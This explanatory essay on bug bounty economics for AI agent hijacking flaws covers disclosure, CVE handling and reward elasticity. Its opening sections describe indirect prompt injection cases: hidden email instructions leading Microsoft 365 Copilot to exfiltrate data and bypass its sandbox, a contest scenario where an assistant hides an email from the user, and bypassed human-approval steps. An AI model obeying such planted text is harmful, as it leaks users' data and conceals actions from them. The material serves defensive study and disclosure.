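# Bug bounty economics and the search for agent hijacking flaws

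## How AI agents are hijacked and how the flaws get reported

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, for example by reading mail, browsing the web or running code. Agent hijacking means making someone else's agent follow an attacker's instructions, usually by planting them in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. Security researchers also call it indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never addresses the agent directly. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives two typical aims: sending out the user's sensitive data, and downloading and running malicious code.

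Makers of AI agents rely partly on outside researchers, who look for security flaws and may report them for pay, to find the flaws that let attackers hijack agents. A bug bounty program is a standing offer by a company or project to pay for valid reports. Researchers could instead spend their time on other software, or sell a flaw to someone who wants to use it. It is therefore unclear whether bounties draw enough skilled effort to find hijacking flaws before attackers do. The answer depends heavily on the type of flaw and who can fix it.

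### A hijack by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's mail, chats and files. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three attacks on it that the security firm Cato Networks had found. All three are "zero-click", meaning they work without the victim opening or clicking anything.

These attacks on Copilot begin the same way, with an email to an employee that contains hidden instructions. The email sits unread in the inbox. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. While searching for relevant material, Copilot retrieves the attacker's email and treats its instructions as if they came from the employee. It then collects confidential information and sends it out.

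Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes attacks that sent data out of Copilot in different ways. In one, Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service sent it to the attacker's server by fetching that image. In another, Copilot saved a document with a link containing the data, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. The most direct attack used Copilot's ability to run code, which was supposed to work only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, but the researchers bypassed that isolation.

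Cato knows of no case in which anyone used the ReLeak attacks on a real victim. The same team had found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, the year before. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, show that it also needed only one crafted email, which got past the classifier Microsoft had built to catch such messages. Microsoft's protections did not stop any of the ReLeak attacks either, and the team concluded that "too little progress has been made." Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing their own tools for indirect prompt injection.

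### Three kinds of flaw

Copilot leaked only because several failures occurred together, but each can occur separately in other agents. Naming them helps because companies pay for them differently.

A *model flaw* is a model's tendency to obey planted text. The best public measurements come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. In one of the 41 staged scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the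 agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models dated from late 2025, and Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The percentages also overstate a real attacker's likely success rate, since contestants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Successes kept rising in step with attempts until the contest closed, which matters more for bug bounty economics because it shows that contestants were not running out of successful attacks. Developers lower the success rate by training the model to resist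 attacks better, since they cannot correct a model flaw by changing a line of code.

A *product flaw* is a dangerous permission, or an open route for data, in the product built around the model. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and some way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft, even if the model is entirely fooled. Microsoft patched ReLeak one route at a time, on three different dates.

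Attackers can exploit some product flaws without planting text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes how the firm Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click from the user before it ran any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge a click and have Claude read the user's mail and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

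Developers build agents on shared software called agent frameworks, such as LangChain and Langflow. A *framework flaw* is a conventional coding error in this software that an attacker can exploit through planted text. The vulnerability database GCVE lists one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the human approval step for the agent's code and run the attacker's code on the machine that hosts the agent. Amazon fixed the error in version 0.8.5, but the fix protects only developers who install that version. Microsoft made its Copilot fixes on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything.

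The rules of bounty programs roughly follow these lines. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March alongside its older program for security flaws, and it moves reports between the two. The safety program accepts a hijack only if the attacker's text works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into breaking its own rules, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for some types. The 50% threshold is not comparable with the contest's percentages, which count every attempt, including clumsy ones. But the threshold does exclude some attacks that would still be useful to an attacker. For example, a trick that works one time in five would be enough for someone who can email a thousand employees.

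The bounty program 0DIN, which accepts reports on 29 agent products from many makers, looks at consequences instead. According to *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026), it grades a hijack by whether the agent reads, changes or executes something it should not, how much harm follows, how little the victim has to do, and how many products share the weakness. 0DIN pays nothing for an attack in which the victim must paste the attacker's text into the agent.

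### From discovery to fix

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The term also covers an exploit for such a flaw, meaning working code or input that uses it in an attack.

The finder can report the flaw to the maker. If the maker runs a bounty program, the report may earn money. A disclosure program offers only a channel for reports and promises no payment, so the finder works for credit, for practice or out of conscience. Either way, the report goes to triage, where staff check whether the flaw is real, new and serious. The requirement that it be new often frustrates finders, because someone else may have reported the flaw first. The later report is then a duplicate and usually unpaid, however much work went into it. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom added another case, in which a company finds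 a flaw internally and receives an outside report of the same flaw months later.

A report accepted at triage leads to a fix and, under a bounty program, a payment. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes an example from GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. A flaw there let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. A researcher with the username joaxcar reported it through GitLab's bounty program, and GitLab fixed it and publicly credited the researcher. Fixes can take months. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft closed the code route on September 17, the document route on November 11 and the image route on November 15, so the last flaw stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Cato reported it. The wait for a fix to EchoLeak lasted from January to June 2025.

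The finder can instead sell to an exploit broker, a firm that buys zero-day exploits and resells them, mostly to governments and their contractors. The buyers want the flaw to stay open, so the maker does not hear of it. The finder can also use the flaw to steal, or do nothing. Doing nothing is probably more common than it sounds, because the program's rules may exclude the flaw, or the likely reward may be too small to justify the hours it takes to write a convincing report. An unreported flaw is still a risk because someone else, possibly an attacker, may find it independently, which security people call rediscovery.

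Flaws that become public usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. The American non-profit MITRE runs the system, and its sole sponsor is the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Approved organisations, often the software's maker, assign the numbers. A pilot scheme would extend that role to leading AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires these companies to notify the supplier before going public. If the supplier can't assign numbers, the AI company may issue one after 72 hours, provided nobody else has.

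A CVE number identifies a flaw without ranking it, and most model flaws do not get one. The chip company NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that they should not. CVE policy requires a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In NVIDIA's view, a model that yields to a hostile prompt is working as designed, and the application around it has failed to contain the result. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting guidance on prompt injection also thought most of the issues arose in applications. NVIDIA's argument has some merit, since a CVE record is most useful when there is a version to upgrade to. But a researcher who finds a new way to fool a model may then have no public record of the finding.

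The industry ranks the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it allows. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 and above as critical. EchoLeak scored 9.3, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The ReLeak flaw in Copilot's code sandbox scored 8.6, which is in the high range, although Microsoft labelled it critical.

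Rapid7 (2023) pointed out when the current version was new that the base score measures severity and is not enough on its own to judge risk. The score does not account for how many organisations run the software, which limits its use for pricing. A 2025 flaw in LangChain, which developers have downloaded hundreds of millions of times, scored 9.3, the same as EchoLeak, a flaw in a single company's product.

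### What a reward has to buy

A bug bounty works only if it attracts skilled researchers early enough for the flaw to be fixed before attackers exploit it. If a valid report arrives a week after a theft, the bounty has failed to do this, even if the report is useful in other ways.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose that researchers who would report a given flaw find it at an average rate of $h$ per year, that attackers find it independently at a rate of $a$ per year and use it at once, and that a fix takes $d$ years from the report. If the rates are constant, the chance that the fix comes first is

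$$P = \frac{h}{h+a}\,e^{-ad}$$

The fraction is the chance that a researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does. The exponential is the chance that no attacker finds it while the maker is working on the fix. Suppose $a = 1$, an illustrative guess because attackers do not publish their finds, and the delay is a quarter of a year, roughly what the slower ReLeak fixes needed. If researchers search as fast as attackers, the fix comes first 39% of the time. If they search three times as fast, it comes first 58% of the time. More searching cannot raise this above 78%, because paying researchers does not shorten the delay. When a researcher sells a flaw to a broker whose customers use it, the find counts towards $a$ instead of $h$, and both changes lower the chance that the fix comes first.

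Microsoft pays to find and fix flaws in Copilot, but if a thief exploits one first, the loss falls mainly on the company whose mail leaks and on the clients and employees whose affairs were in it. Microsoft bears only part of the loss, through lost business and embarrassment. Suppose a leak would cost customers $10 million and Microsoft $1 million. Microsoft sets the reward for reporting the flaw, and an amount that looks extravagant compared with its own loss could be a bargain compared with its customers' loss. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders in this way an externality.

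The gap is wider for frameworks. The people who maintain a free framework may earn nothing from the companies that build on it, so they have little money to pay researchers, and businesses they have never dealt with suffer the losses. At the July forum of the CVE Program, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, said that organisations that depend on such software should contribute expertise, patches and tooling rather than leave the whole burden to the maintainers.

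CAISI found that attacks which beat the more robust models in Gray Swan's contest were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, so a model developer that pays people to search for flaws also pays for information its competitors could use. Sharing the cost is one way around this. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty with other leading developers, again run by Gray Swan, for hijacks of agents in the form companies ship them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic contest of its kind so far.

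## How a researcher decides which program to work on

Researchers choose their own targets, so a bounty program has to compete for their time with other programs and with ordinary paid work.

### Expected gain and the break-even reward

Suppose a researcher is thinking of spending $h$ hours on one product. An hour is worth $c$, meaning what it would earn in its next-best use, so the search costs $ch$ whether or not it turns anything up. Let $p$ be the chance of finding a valid flaw in that time, and $d$ the chance that the flaw is a duplicate. The researcher then ends up with a payable report with probability $p(1-d)$. The program advertises a reward $R$ and on average pays a share $q$ of it. (The letters $h$ and $d$ meant other things in the earlier formula for the race against attackers.)

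$$\text{Expected gain} = p(1-d)\,qR - ch$$

Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even reward, the lowest advertised figure at which the search is worth starting:

$$R^{*} = \frac{ch}{p(1-d)\,q}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A search of 200 hours at $75 an hour costs $15,000. The researcher has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, a find has a 30% chance of being an unpaid duplicate, and the researcher expects a paid find to earn 70% of the advertised reward. The expected payout is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7% of the advertised reward, so the researcher breaks even only if that reward is about $102,000. This is nearly seven times the cost of the search, mainly because about four searches in five earn nothing. Over five such searches, about half a year of full-time work, the researcher would have a 31% chance of earning nothing.

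The formula leaves out risk, and a researcher who needs steady income would want more than the break-even figure. It also assumes that each search finds at most one flaw, which is too pessimistic for some products.

### What researchers say they look for

Few researchers can calculate this, since they don't know the values of most of the terms, but their stated priorities fit the formula fairly well. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 researchers to list what influences them. They then had 159 researchers rate the resulting 54 factors on seven-point scales, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

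From the ratings they calculated a "worth" for each factor. If two factors have worths $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$, the chance that a researcher puts the first above the second is $\pi_j/(\pi_j+\pi_k)$. The table below lists some of the factors in choosing a program. The last column, added here, shows where each would enter the formula.

| Factor | Worth | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (which products and flaws the program accepts) | 0.156 | $p$ |
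| Expected reward | 0.120 | $qR$ |
| Table of rewards by type of flaw | 0.117 | $R$ |
| Familiar technology | 0.113 | $p$, $h$ |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.098 | nowhere |
| Program's reputation among researchers | 0.086 | mostly $q$ |
| Chance to learn a new technology | 0.064 | nowhere |
| Saturation (how many others are searching) | 0.047 | $p$, $d$ |
| Age of the program | 0.023 | $p$, $d$ |

A researcher would rank scope above reward about 57% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gives them more places to find flaws. Several described accepting a lower reward for a better chance of finding a flaw. Three paid most attention to the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws, mainly because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. Another sometimes looked for programs that pay no money, since flaws are easier to find there.

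Akgul and colleagues' sample leaves out most people who tried bug hunting and gave up. They recruited many of the raters by writing to 586 people who had a public report from the first half of 2020. The raters also answered before AI agents were a target.

### The chance of finding something

Most beginners are very unlikely to find a bug. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) analysed Google's internal records and found that the vast majority of new researchers never report anything that leads to a confirmed bug in a product.

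The odds also change as a researcher stays with one program. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programs for many organisations. They write the expected payoff from a researcher's $k$-th find as

$$U_k = P_k \times R_k$$

where $P_k$ is the chance of getting as far as a $k$-th find and $R_k$ is the total reward earned by then. Within a single program, the total reward grew as $k^{1.40}$, faster than the number of finds, because later finds paid better. But the chance fell as $k^{-1.85}$, which more than cancelled the growth, so the payoff fell as $k^{-0.45}$. By the tenth find the total reward is about 25 times the first, the chance of getting there is about one-seventieth, and the expected payoff is down to roughly 35% of where it started.

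When Maillart and colleagues instead count a researcher's finds across all programs, the chance falls only as $k^{-1.05}$ and the payoff rises slowly, as $k^{0.19}$. A researcher who wants to keep earning should therefore continue to switch programs.

Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each person's skills and habits are suited to finding only some of a product's flaws. Once those flaws are gone, the same person struggles to find more, while a newcomer may find some quickly. This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it, because a researcher who leaves out of boredom lowers $P_k$ just as much as one who has run out of flaws to find. The researchers also had no record of the hours people spent, so they could not weigh the rewards of a program against the time it took.

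New programs draw researchers away from old ones. Discoveries fell off after a launch roughly as $1/t^{0.4}$, so a program receives them at about 40% of the earlier rate once it is ten times as old. In the simplest of the team's regressions, each additional program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. The effect of how well the new programs paid was less clear, and was significant in only one of the three regressions that tested it. New programs seem to attract researchers mainly because nobody has searched them thoroughly yet. Interviewees in Akgul and colleagues' study mostly agreed, although six preferred older programs, partly because the staff of those programs had more experience handling reports.

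Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of researchers switched between Google's own programs, probably because the programs cover different kinds of software. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) reports that people who stay with one project have different motives from people who roam. A company that wants its software searched thoroughly needs both, since a roaming researcher may leave before reaching the flaws that take months to understand.

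### Duplicates and reduced payments

The chance of a duplicate depends on how many people are searching and how quickly the company fixes what they report. If a reported flaw stays open for three months, as the slower ReLeak flaws did, every researcher who finds and reports it in that time files a duplicate. Six of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees blamed duplicates on slow fixes. Three said duplicates mostly affect people who look for easy flaws.

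Duplicate reports become more common when more researchers look for bugs. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study by Zrahia and colleagues of the COVID-19 pandemic, when more people took up bug hunting. The study found that valid duplicates increased disproportionately, which reduced each researcher's expected reward.

It is easy to overestimate $q$, the share of the advertised reward that a program actually pays. Google's tables list maximum rewards, and its reviewers add bonuses or make deductions, for example when an attack works only in limited conditions or the report is poor. Until July 2024, the highest reward in Google's main program was $31,337, while the average payment per flaw was $1,507. Google then raised the maximum to $101,010, and the average over the next six months was $4,175. Dividing the average by the maximum does not give $q$,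 because most of the flaws were of types that could never have earned the maximum. But a researcher who budgets on the maximum will overestimate the average payment by a factor of more than 20. The 70% in the worked example makes sense only if the advertised reward is the one for that exact type of flaw.

### Experts, non-experts and attackers

The formula takes the odds as given, although they depend on how hard everyone else is searching. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models the search as a race that only the first finder wins. In the model, experts can find severe flaws, while non-experts can find only minor ones, which earn them money but no reputation. Attackers look only for severe flaws, because minor ones are hardly worth exploiting.

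Each expert decides how much effort $e$ to put in. Effort costs $we^2/2$, so every extra unit costs more than the last. Let $K$ be the chance that the product contains a severe flaw, $B$ the bounty, $r$ the value of the reputation gained, $n$ the number of experts and $m$ the number of attackers. In the model, an extra unit of effort raises an expert's chance of being first by $1/(n+m)$. The expert keeps adding effort until the extra expected reward, $K(B+r)/(n+m)$, equals the extra cost, $we$. This gives

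$$e = \frac{K\,(B+r)}{(n+m)\,w}$$

Attackers follow the same rule, with the expected proceeds of a theft in place of $B+r$ and a cost of effort of their own.

If the number of searchers doubles, each expert does half as much. Their combined effort still rises as more experts join, but by less each time. In the model, a dollar's worth of recognition has the same effect on effort as a dollar of bounty. But Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the company's most profitable bounty by only 50 cents.

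Wang and colleagues describe a similar division at Google, between professionals who search for flaws for a living and the larger number of people who come across one while using a product. In the formula, $p$ is 1 for these incidental finders because they already have the flaw, and the only hours that count are those spent writing it up. With ten hours of writing and the other invented values as before, the break-even reward is about $1,500. A modest reward is therefore enough to make them file a report, though a professional may not start looking even for a much larger one.

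The main version of Gal-Or and colleagues' model fixes the number of researchers in advance, so it covers how hard they search a product but not whether they choose to work on it. Oyama and colleagues add that choice by having researchers join a program until the expected payoff only just covers the cost of taking part.

The cost of taking part has gone up. Some programs now require a working demonstration of every flaw. The platform Cantina takes a deposit with each report, and another platform, Immunefi, limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn a first payment. In Oyama and colleagues' numerical example, a 36% rise in the cost of taking part cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9 if the bounty stays the same. They chose those costs to illustrate the effect, so the size of the drop means little, but the example shows how a small fixed cost can matter when competition has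 already reduced the expected gain.

### What the money leaves out

Some of what researchers get from a search has no price. Learning and enjoyment come even from a search that finds nothing, while reputation generally needs an accepted report. If $v$ is the value of the learning and enjoyment and $r$ again the value of the reputation, then

$$\text{Expected gain} = p(1-d)(qR + r) + v - ch$$

In the invented example, learning something worth $3,000 from the search lowers the break-even reward by about $20,000. Reputation worth $3,000 lowers it by only about $4,300, because the researcher will probably not gain that reputation.

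Akgul and colleagues' results suggest that the typical researcher values learning almost as much as money. Among the benefits of bug hunting, money had a worth of 0.191 and learning 0.170. Enjoyment came third. Eighteen interviewees said they learn by reading other people's published reports, so a company can attract attention cheaply by publishing reports of the flaws it has fixed.

Reputation ranked second from last among the benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the weight that Gal-Or and colleagues give it. Researchers may have ranked it low because they treat it as a means of getting paid. Five interviewees said reputation brings invitations to private programs, and nine said that researchers without it are not taken seriously when they report a flaw.

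*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this complaint in 9,942 published HackerOne reports. Among 259 pairs of reports with nearly identical content but different outcomes, the researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In one pair, which described the same weakness with similar demonstrations, Palo Alto Software accepted the report from a researcher with a reputation score of 8,342, and Kubernetes rejected the one from a researcher with a score of 44. The reports concerned different products, so both decisions may have been right. Experienced researchers probably also explain the danger better, so the pattern is only weak evidence of favouritism.

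Legal safety matters to researchers, although the basic formula omits it. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Only four of the 56 people in the first survey thought to mention it, but the raters placed it among the top five factors in choosing a program. Six interviewees would not consider a program without one.

Researchers ranked slow or missing replies to their reports as the biggest challenge, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lower severity rating than they expected. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees had disagreed with a company's evaluation of a flaw. Oyama and colleagues mention a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Triage staff closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required a real attack.

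Such disputes take time and reduce how much of the reward a researcher can count on. They can also lead people to leave the system. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope, and one said that exploiting flaws becomes more tempting after a bad experience.

Irregular income is the other deterrent. One researcher described "days or even weeks where I don't find any single bug." Of the 115 raters who gave their yearly income from bounties, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned $75,000 or more. More than half of the raters spent under ten hours a week on bounty work. At that pace, the 200-hour search in the example takes more than 20 weeks, long enough for a rival to report the flaw first.

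### What changes when the target is an AI agent

Many makers of AI products have no program for a researcher to consider. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among the policies that dealt with such flaws, 71% accepted prompt injection and 27% accepted jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that some AI programs are open only to invited researchers. Researchers look at scope first, so vague or narrow rules probably deter them more than a modest reward would.

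Searching an agent for flaws takes money as well as time. To test an attack like ReLeak, a researcher needs an account to play the victim, with the assistant switched on and enough realistic mail and files for it to search. On a metered product, the researcher also pays for the model's use in every attempt. In the invented example, each dollar spent in advance adds almost seven dollars to the break-even reward, because the researcher loses that dollar whenever the search fails.

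Showing that an attack works is also difficult, because an agent may obey planted text on one run and ignore it on the next, whereas a conventional coding error usually behaves the same way each time. Suppose triage staff check OpenAI's 50% success threshold with ten attempts. An attack that works 60% of the time will fall short of five successes in about one check out of six, and one that works 40% of the time will pass more than a third of the checks. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing more before they report, but that takes more time and model usage.

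If the researcher in the earlier example also spends $1,500 on accounts and model usage, and one valid find in six fails the check, the break-even reward rises from about $102,000 to about $135,000.

Duplicates are also harder to predict for model flaws. Two researchers may fool the same model with different texts, and the company has to decide whether they have found one flaw or two. If it treats every successful text as another instance of a known weakness, almost every report of a model flaw will count as a duplicate. The risk is lower for product and framework flaws because a missing permission check is easy to distinguish from another error elsewhere in the code.

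The skills needed are partly new, which could deter researchers or attract them. Researchers prefer technology they know, and 11 of the 56 people in Akgul and colleagues' first survey listed targets outside their expertise as a challenge. But researchers who enter a field with few experts have fewer rivals and learn more from the search. One interviewee had learned GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services, to pursue a single flaw. Some agent flaws also require little retraining to find. For example, someone used to testing browser extensions could have recognised Manifold Security's forged click in Claude for Chrome.

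## How much more researchers find when rewards rise

A company that is thinking of raising its rewards needs to know how many more flaws the extra money will bring in. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of supply, which here means the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward:

$$\eta = \frac{\Delta Q/Q}{\Delta R/R}$$

Suppose a program raises its reward by 50%, from $1,000 to $1,500, and the number of flaws reported each month rises by 10%, from 40 to 44. The elasticity is 10% divided by 50%, or 0.2. If monthly reports had instead risen by 75%, to 70, the elasticity would be 1.5. Economists call supply inelastic when its elasticity is below 1.

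When supply is inelastic, extra flaws are expensive because the program also pays the higher reward for flaws researchers would have reported anyway. In the first case, the monthly bill rises from $40,000 to $66,000, so each of the four extra flaws costs $6,500, more than four times the new reward. That may still be worth paying if the flaws are serious.

Published estimates of the elasticity run from 0.1 to more than 7. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts.

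### Ordinary reports on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, made the first academic estimate of how much more researchers find when rewards rise, using HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020. The data included more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual programs and over 50,000 valid reports. The median program received four valid reports a month, and the median bounty was about $367.

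Sridhar and Ng used regression to estimate how the number of valid reports varied with the bounty, holding constant the program's age, the company's industry, revenue and fame, the time it took to fix flaws, and the number of new programs launching on the platform. Doubling the average bounty was associated with roughly one more valid report every two months. At the median, this is an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, and they conclude that researchers' motives are largely non-monetary.

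A regression can mislead when two factors affect each other. Slow fixes may discourage researchers, for example, but a flood of reports also slows fixes. Sridhar and Ng addressed this with instrumental variables. An instrument affects the outcome only by changing the suspect factor. For the number of new programs, they used the data breaches made public over the previous nine months, since news of breaches may lead company boards to start a program. For the time to fix flaws, they used the program's fix time from three months earlier. The method first predicts each suspect factor from its instrument, then uses the predictions in the main regression in place of the real values.

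But they had no instrument for the bounty itself, so their elasticity is still a correlation. A company may raise its bounties because reports have fallen, which would make higher pay look less effective than it is. The regression also leaves out severity. Severe flaws are rarer and earn more, so a month with one severe flaw can combine a high average bounty with a low count. Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low for this reason. The estimate could also be too high, because they had no reliable measure of scope, and programs that pay more may also open more of their software to researchers.

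The elasticity of about 0.2 applies to the median program, which receives four reports a month. The regression relates the number of reports to the logarithm of the bounty, so the elasticity equals the coefficient, 0.79, divided by the program's monthly reports. It is 0.79 for a program that receives one report a month and 0.04 for one that receives twenty. This pattern comes from the form of the equation, so it is not evidence that researchers care less about pay when they report to busy programs.

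Ng was a data scientist at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies can run useful programs on small bounties. But HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners hardly respond to price, while the best researchers, who have plenty of other opportunities, respond more. If the managers are right, an average over all reports understates the response of the people most likely to find serious flaws.

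### Google's increase in July 2024

Google's July 2024 increase in the rewards for its main program was closer to an experiment. Those rewards had stayed largely unchanged since 2013. The top reward more than tripled, while rewards for flaws in Google's least important products stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months starting in July. Their data cover 957 distinct flaws from 487 researchers, with duplicate reports merged. They used two Google programs with unchanged rewards as a comparison group, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. Those programs received 367 flaws from 199 researchers. The team excluded flaws found through research grants and live events, which Google often aims at top researchers. Leaving these out probably makes the measured response smaller, because the grants and events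 drew some of the best researchers away from ordinary bounty work.

The main program received about 13 more flaws a month after the increase, a rise of 37%. The average payment rose by 177%, so the elasticity is about 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate. To test whether the higher rewards caused the rise in flaws, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July and another to the months after, and measured the jump between the two. They estimated a jump of ten flaws a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 28. The monthly totals vary too much for six months of data to show whether the higher rewards were the cause.

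The results are stronger for some kinds of valuable flaw. Google's reviewers give each flaw a tier, based on the importance of the affected product, and a severity, based on how dangerous the attack is. They also mark reports of exceptional quality as high merit. One flaw can be in all three of the valuable groups in the table below. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. The first column of p-values compares the monthly averages before and after the increase, and the second tests for a jump in July.

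| Type of flaw | Extra flaws a month | p-value, averages | p-value, jump in July | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.023 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 3.2 | under 0.001 | 0.067 | 1.34 |
| Top tier | 3.0 | under 0.001 | 0.028 | 7.24 |

High-severity flaws rose by 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, but the average payment for them more than tripled, from $2,292 to $7,558, so their elasticity is hardly higher than for flaws in general. High-merit flaws tripled from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment rose from $5,064 to $13,017. Their estimated elasticity is 1.34, but the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so the true figure may be well below 1.

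For top-tier flaws the interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44, and even 2.20 would be a strong response. The top tier is also the only group with a statistically significant jump in July, which Wang and colleagues consider their closest thing to causal evidence. The two comparison programs had no significant change in any type of flaw.

The top-tier estimate is based on very few flaws, since three more a month is only 18 more over six months. If the average payment for these flaws doubled, an elasticity of 7.24 would imply a starting rate of about 0.4 a month, or seven or eight flaws in the previous year and a half. Three more finds in that earlier period would have lowered the elasticity to about 5. Google also redrew its public reward table in July 2024, with new definitions for the most valuable products. If reviewers became more willing to label a flaw as top-tier, some of the rise came from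 the change in labeling.

There is also a problem with dividing one large percentage by another. A move from 100 to 300 is a rise of 200%, but the move back is a fall of only 67%, so the answer depends on the starting point. Logarithms avoid this:

$$\eta_{\log} = \frac{\ln(Q_1/Q_0)}{\ln(R_1/R_0)}$$

Here 0 marks the values before the increase and 1 the values after it. By this measure, the elasticity rises to 0.37 for high-severity flaws and falls to 1.20 for high-merit flaws. The top-tier figure falls to about 3, again assuming the average payment doubled. The order is the same, but the elasticities are closer together than the published figures suggest.

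Elasticity is also a poor guide to value for money. Google's monthly bill for high-severity flaws rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, so each extra flaw cost about $17,000 if the higher rewards led to all the extra finds. Each extra high-merit flaw also cost about $17,000. The elasticity for those flaws was more than five times as high, but Google was already paying more for them. In either case, $17,000 would be cheap for a flaw that could lead to anything like the $10 million leak imagined earlier.

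### Who found the extra flaws

Wang and colleagues divided the researchers into veterans, who had reported something to the program before the increase, and newcomers. The veterans' share of all flaws hardly changed, but they contributed more top-tier and high-merit flaws than before. Over the same period, the mix of flaws shifted away from one of the middle tiers. The veterans seem to have moved from medium-value targets to the ones that now paid best.

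The number of newcomers each month stayed roughly flat through the end of 2024, but a small group of them found much more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Because several people did this, a single exceptional person does not explain the result. Most of those who found high-value flaws had not come from Google's other programs. The higher rewards may have attracted more skilled people, made newcomers work harder, or drawn researchers away from other companies, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

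Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing professionals from incidental researchers, who come across flaws while using a product. Once the reward is enough to justify writing up a flaw, raising it does not help incidental researchers find more, but it can change where professionals search. Since most participants are incidental researchers, the number of participants can stay flat even when professionals respond strongly. This explanation is convincing, but the team had no independent information on which researchers were professionals.

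One version of the paper concludes that raising rewards is a way to attract "new talent and higher participation". Another concludes more cautiously that higher rewards can attract skilled researchers but may not attract inexperienced ones. The second conclusion fits the 2024 figures better.

### Later data and other explanations

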